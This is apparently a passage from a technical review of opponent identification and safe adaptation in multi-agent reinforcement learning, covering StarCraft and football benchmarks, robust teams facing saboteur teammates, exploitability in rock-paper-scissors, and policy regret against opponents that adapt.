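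The StarCraft tests used teams of three to five units against enemy teams that had stopped learning and did not change during a battle. With three stalkers against three zealots, the enemies used in training were produced by the VDN and QMIX algorithms, and the unfamiliar ones by QTRAN. SLICR won 100% of battles against the familiar enemies after about 700,000 training steps, while LIAM won about 40% after a million. Against the unfamiliar enemies, SLICR won about 90% and LIAM almost none. On two other maps, SLICR's lead was at most 30 percentage points.

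LIAM trained on the benchmark's usual reward and SLICR on a reward derived from its logical formula, so the gap between them does not show how much identifying the enemy helps. Without the formula reward, SLICR's win rate on the stalker map fell by up to 30 points against familiar enemies and up to 35 against unfamiliar ones. Removing the opponent summary while keeping the reward gives a cleaner comparison. The table gives median results, with football scores as goals in 100 attempts by a single attacker.

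| Test | One answer to all, familiar | One answer to all, unfamiliar | With identification, familiar | With identification, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines v 3 | 96% | 87% | 99% | 89% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots v the same | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 stalkers v 3 zealots | 98% | 87% | 100% | 86% |
| Football, defenders chasing from behind | 12 | 14 | 47 | 37 |
| Football, two defenders in front | 24 | 12 | 40 | 44 |

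In StarCraft, one strategy worked about equally well against all the opponents, so there was little to gain from telling them apart. Kiting, for example, works whichever stalker the zealots chase. In football, identification multiplied the score by 1.7 to 3.9. The defenders had learned to sit deep, hold a line further up the pitch or press the ball, and an attacker's best run plausibly depends on which of these it faces. The football network with identification was also nearly twice as large as the one without, which may explain some of the gain.

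### A fixed task with 189 enemy set-ups

*SLICR*'s StarCraft battles had at most five enemy teams in each set. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varies the enemy far more while keeping the maps and squads the same. In a fast reimplementation of SMAC, the researchers combined settings for whether the enemy shoots, whom it attacks, how it moves and whether it sticks to a target. This gave 63 scripts, each used at three starting distances, for a total of 189 set-ups. The team faces one set-up per battle without knowing which.

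The researchers compared plain MAPPO, MAPPO with a network that infers the set-up from the battle so far, and their own method, LEICA. Each method trained for 10 million steps on a small, medium or large group of set-ups and was then also tested on unfamiliar ones. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over five maps and eight runs per map, with familiar set-ups before the slash and unfamiliar ones after it.

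| Method | 3 set-ups in training | 10 in training | 30 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 76 / 67 | 54 / 20 | 54 / 17 |
| MAPPO with inference | 83 / 75 | 56 / 27 | 54 / 18 |
| LEICA | 95 / 89 | 76 / 55 | 64 / 34 |

Inference alone helped a little when there were few set-ups and hardly at all when there were 30. The columns use different scripts, so the falling numbers are not evidence that variety in training does harm.

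LEICA also infers the set-up, but it adds a reward for actions that are likely to influence what the enemy does next. It divides the battle state into features that the team's actions change immediately, such as its own positions and the enemy's health, and features that the enemy mostly controls, such as enemy positions. A learned model estimates which of the team's changes affect the enemy's later behaviour. Early in training, the reward came mostly from changes in the team's own positions, because moving a marine changes whom the enemy follows and shoots. Later, more of it came from changes in enemy health.

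Without this reward, the version of LEICA used for these comparisons won only 28% of its battles against unfamiliar set-ups in the medium group, down from 57%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how to steer the enemy rather than from recognising it. Recognising an enemy helps a team little if it has not learned a good response. Even with LEICA, the team lost two thirds of its battles against unfamiliar set-ups in the large group, although some of those set-ups differed from a training set-up in only one setting.

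### When a teammate may be the opponent

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies a team in which an adversary may have taken over one member. The others know neither which member it is nor the adversary's goal. A team trained only against the worst possible adversary is badly prepared for milder ones or for a faulty teammate.

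Their method, BATPAL, sorts saboteurs by severity. Let $V_{\max}$ be the reward of an intact team, $V_{\min}$ its reward against the worst saboteur, and $V$ its reward against the one in question, with the other members always playing their ordinary policy. The severity is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

If an intact team earns 100 points and the worst saboteur cuts that to 20, a saboteur that cuts it to 60 has severity 0.5. BATPAL divides the severity range from 0 to 1 into bands, trains the most harmful saboteur it can find in each band for each possible victim, and trains the team to act on its belief about which of these saboteurs it faces. In theory, with four bands, a team playing the right policy for the second band earns at most 40 points less than it would with the best reply to the actual saboteur. With a single band, the limit is 80 points.

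To use the right policy, the team must first recognise the band. Kazari and Dán prove that saboteurs of different severity must behave differently, by at least an amount that grows with the square of the gap in the team's reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, saboteurs that leave the team with total rewards of 60 and 20 might still differ so little that telling them apart with 95% confidence takes nearly 40 steps. Both proofs assume that agents see the full state. In experiments on several benchmarks, BATPAL outperformed earlier robust methods against a wide variety of attacks.

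An agent may also need to identify honest teammates it has never met. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a single learner looks up similar past behaviour of teammates and opponents and uses it to adjust the weights of its own policy network.

### What an opponent can do to a team that adapts

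Exploiting an opponent's habit usually means leaving the equilibrium, which makes the player exploitable too. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, always playing rock earns an average of 0.4 per round, but it loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to paper. Playing rock with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise choosing evenly among the three moves earns $0.4\varepsilon$ per round but risks losing $\varepsilon$, 2.5 times the expected gain.

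An opponent can exploit this by faking a habit. Suppose it favours scissors until the learner starts playing rock, then switches to paper. While the learner is still playing the even mixture, favouring scissors doesn't lower the opponent's average score, because every move averages zero against that mixture. Once the learner starts playing rock, the opponent loses 0.4 points per round until it switches to paper, and then wins a full point per round until the learner responds.

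A learner that needs a lot of evidence to revise its estimate of the opponent's strategy is hard to mislead but slow to correct a mistake, like the marines that took 46 shots to do so. One that reacts quickly corrects its mistakes sooner, but an opponent can mislead it in a few rounds. No reaction speed removes the problem, so the safeguards limit how far the learner departs from equilibrium.

The simplest safeguard is to cap $\varepsilon$. With a cap of 0.25, the learner earns 0.1 per round from the scissors player and loses at most 0.25 per round on average, whatever the opponent does. A more ambitious rule, which Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm analysed in 2015, is to risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. This rule preserves the equilibrium's guarantee, but in rock-paper-scissors it leaves the learner nothing to risk, because the even mixture earns nothing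 from mistakes. In poker, an opponent's mistakes lose money to an equilibrium strategy, so the learner has winnings to risk.

### Safe adaptation in simulated robots

Neither rule is practical when nobody can compute the equilibrium. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, replace it with a population of stored opponents. In their two games, a learner and an opponent each control half of one simulated robot body, either a swimmer or an ant. The learner earns reward when the body moves forward, and the opponent earns reward when it moves backward.

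Both sides first trained as groups of five policies, and the researchers trained a separate exploiter to beat the learners. They then froze the exploiter, recorded ten episodes against it, and used these to build a model of it for the learners to practise against. They trained the model to copy the recorded actions, stay close to the stored opponents, and keep beating the learners as they improved.

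Meanwhile, a second exploiter, which began as a copy of the first, kept training against the learners to find new weaknesses. The table shows the learners' adaptation and robustness scores. An adaptation score of 1 means a learner did as well as one trained directly against the first exploiter, and a robustness score of 1 means it did as well as one trained only against the stored opponents.

| Learners practised against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
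|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first exploiter itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored opponents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Model not tied to stored opponents | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |

The full model achieved at least half of the available gain with little or no loss of robustness. When the model was trained only to copy the recordings and win, the learners became easier to exploit than if they had trained against the real exploiter. Ten episodes cover a small part of what an opponent might do, and nothing kept the model's behavior realistic outside that part.

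The model's third objective, winning against the learners, made no useful difference for the swimmer, but without it the ant's robustness fell from 0.79 to 0.25. One caveat is that Shen and How chose the method's settings by looking at rewards against the same two exploiters. The learners also adapted between matches rather than during them, because although they needed only ten recorded episodes, they practised for millions of steps.

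### Regret when the opponent reacts

The usual theoretical measure of a learner is its regret, how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action throughout. *Online learning* algorithms, which learn as the game goes on, can shrink average regret per round towards zero even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. But this measure assumes that the opponent would have played the same moves whatever the learner did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this makes ordinary regret inadequate when the opponent reacts, and propose policy regret instead.

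Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's moves so far. Over $T$ rounds, the two measures are

$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock whenever your last move was paper and otherwise chooses evenly at random, always playing rock earns you an average payoff of zero. Any other fixed move would also have averaged zero against the same sequence of opponent moves, so your ordinary regret per round is close to zero. But if you had always played paper, the opponent would have played rock and lost every round after the first, so your policy regret is about 1 per round.

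Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret either. Suppose the opponent instead answers paper with 80% paper and 20% rock. Always playing paper earns 0.2 per round, more than repeating any other move, so it has no policy regret. Scissors would have earned 0.6 against those same replies, so the ordinary regret is 0.4 per round. A learner with no policy regret may still not be playing as well as possible, because policy regret compares it only with players who repeat one action. Here, alternating paper and scissors would earn 0.3 per round.

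Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only the payoffs of its own actions can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent could secretly pick one move. If you open with that move, the opponent plays the move that loses to it in every later round; otherwise, the opponent plays all three moves with equal probability forever. You have a one-in-three chance of opening with the right move, and you can't undo a wrong guess later.

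If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ moves, the learner can succeed by repeating each action for a batch of rounds longer than $m$. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current action, so the payoffs show what that action earns in the long run. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that this works with any algorithm that has low ordinary regret, though the bound is somewhat worse. If ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, batches of length $L$ give regret of about $\sqrt{TL}$, plus a term of about $mT/L$ for the first $m$ rounds of each batch. Setting $L$ near $T^{1/3}$ makes both terms grow like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 points rather than 1,000.

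Games with many steps are harder because the learner must compare whole policies instead of single moves. In 2021 Yi Tian and colleagues studied learners that face an arbitrary opponent and cannot see its actions. They proved that the number of matches needed to do as well as the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of a match. They also gave an algorithm for a much easier goal, earning close to the value of the game on average.

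Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin showed in 2022 that a learner can efficiently match the best fixed policy if the opponent reveals its policy after every match and either side's set of policies is small. If the opponent's policy stays hidden, the problem can be hard even when both sets are small. OPS-DeMo avoids this difficulty because it starts with a list of the opponent's possible policies and a response to each.

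### Opponents that adapt at the same speed

Most of these systems have faced opponents that do not adapt to them. SLICR's enemy teams stay fixed, LEICA's enemies keep one script per battle, and OPS-DeMo's partner switches on a timetable, regardless of what the other predator does. BATPAL's saboteur keeps the same aim throughout an episode. A win rate against such opponents measures how well a system recognises set patterns of play, but not how well it does against an opponent that deliberately misleads it.

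The closest test of an opponent that adapts as fast as the learners is Shen and How's second exploiter, which took one training step for each of theirs. The test has only one player on each side, and both adapt through long practice, not within a match. The LEICA study includes a small test in a game of tag, where predators and prey trained against each other at the same time. Replacing a MAPPO policy with a LEICA policy on one side improved that side's score by 4% to 5%. However, the final scores came from matches between finished policies, so neither side was still adapting.

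ROA-Star is a StarCraft program that learns to predict its opponent's strategy during a game. The three professionals who played it adapted between games while its network stayed fixed, and its win rate fell.
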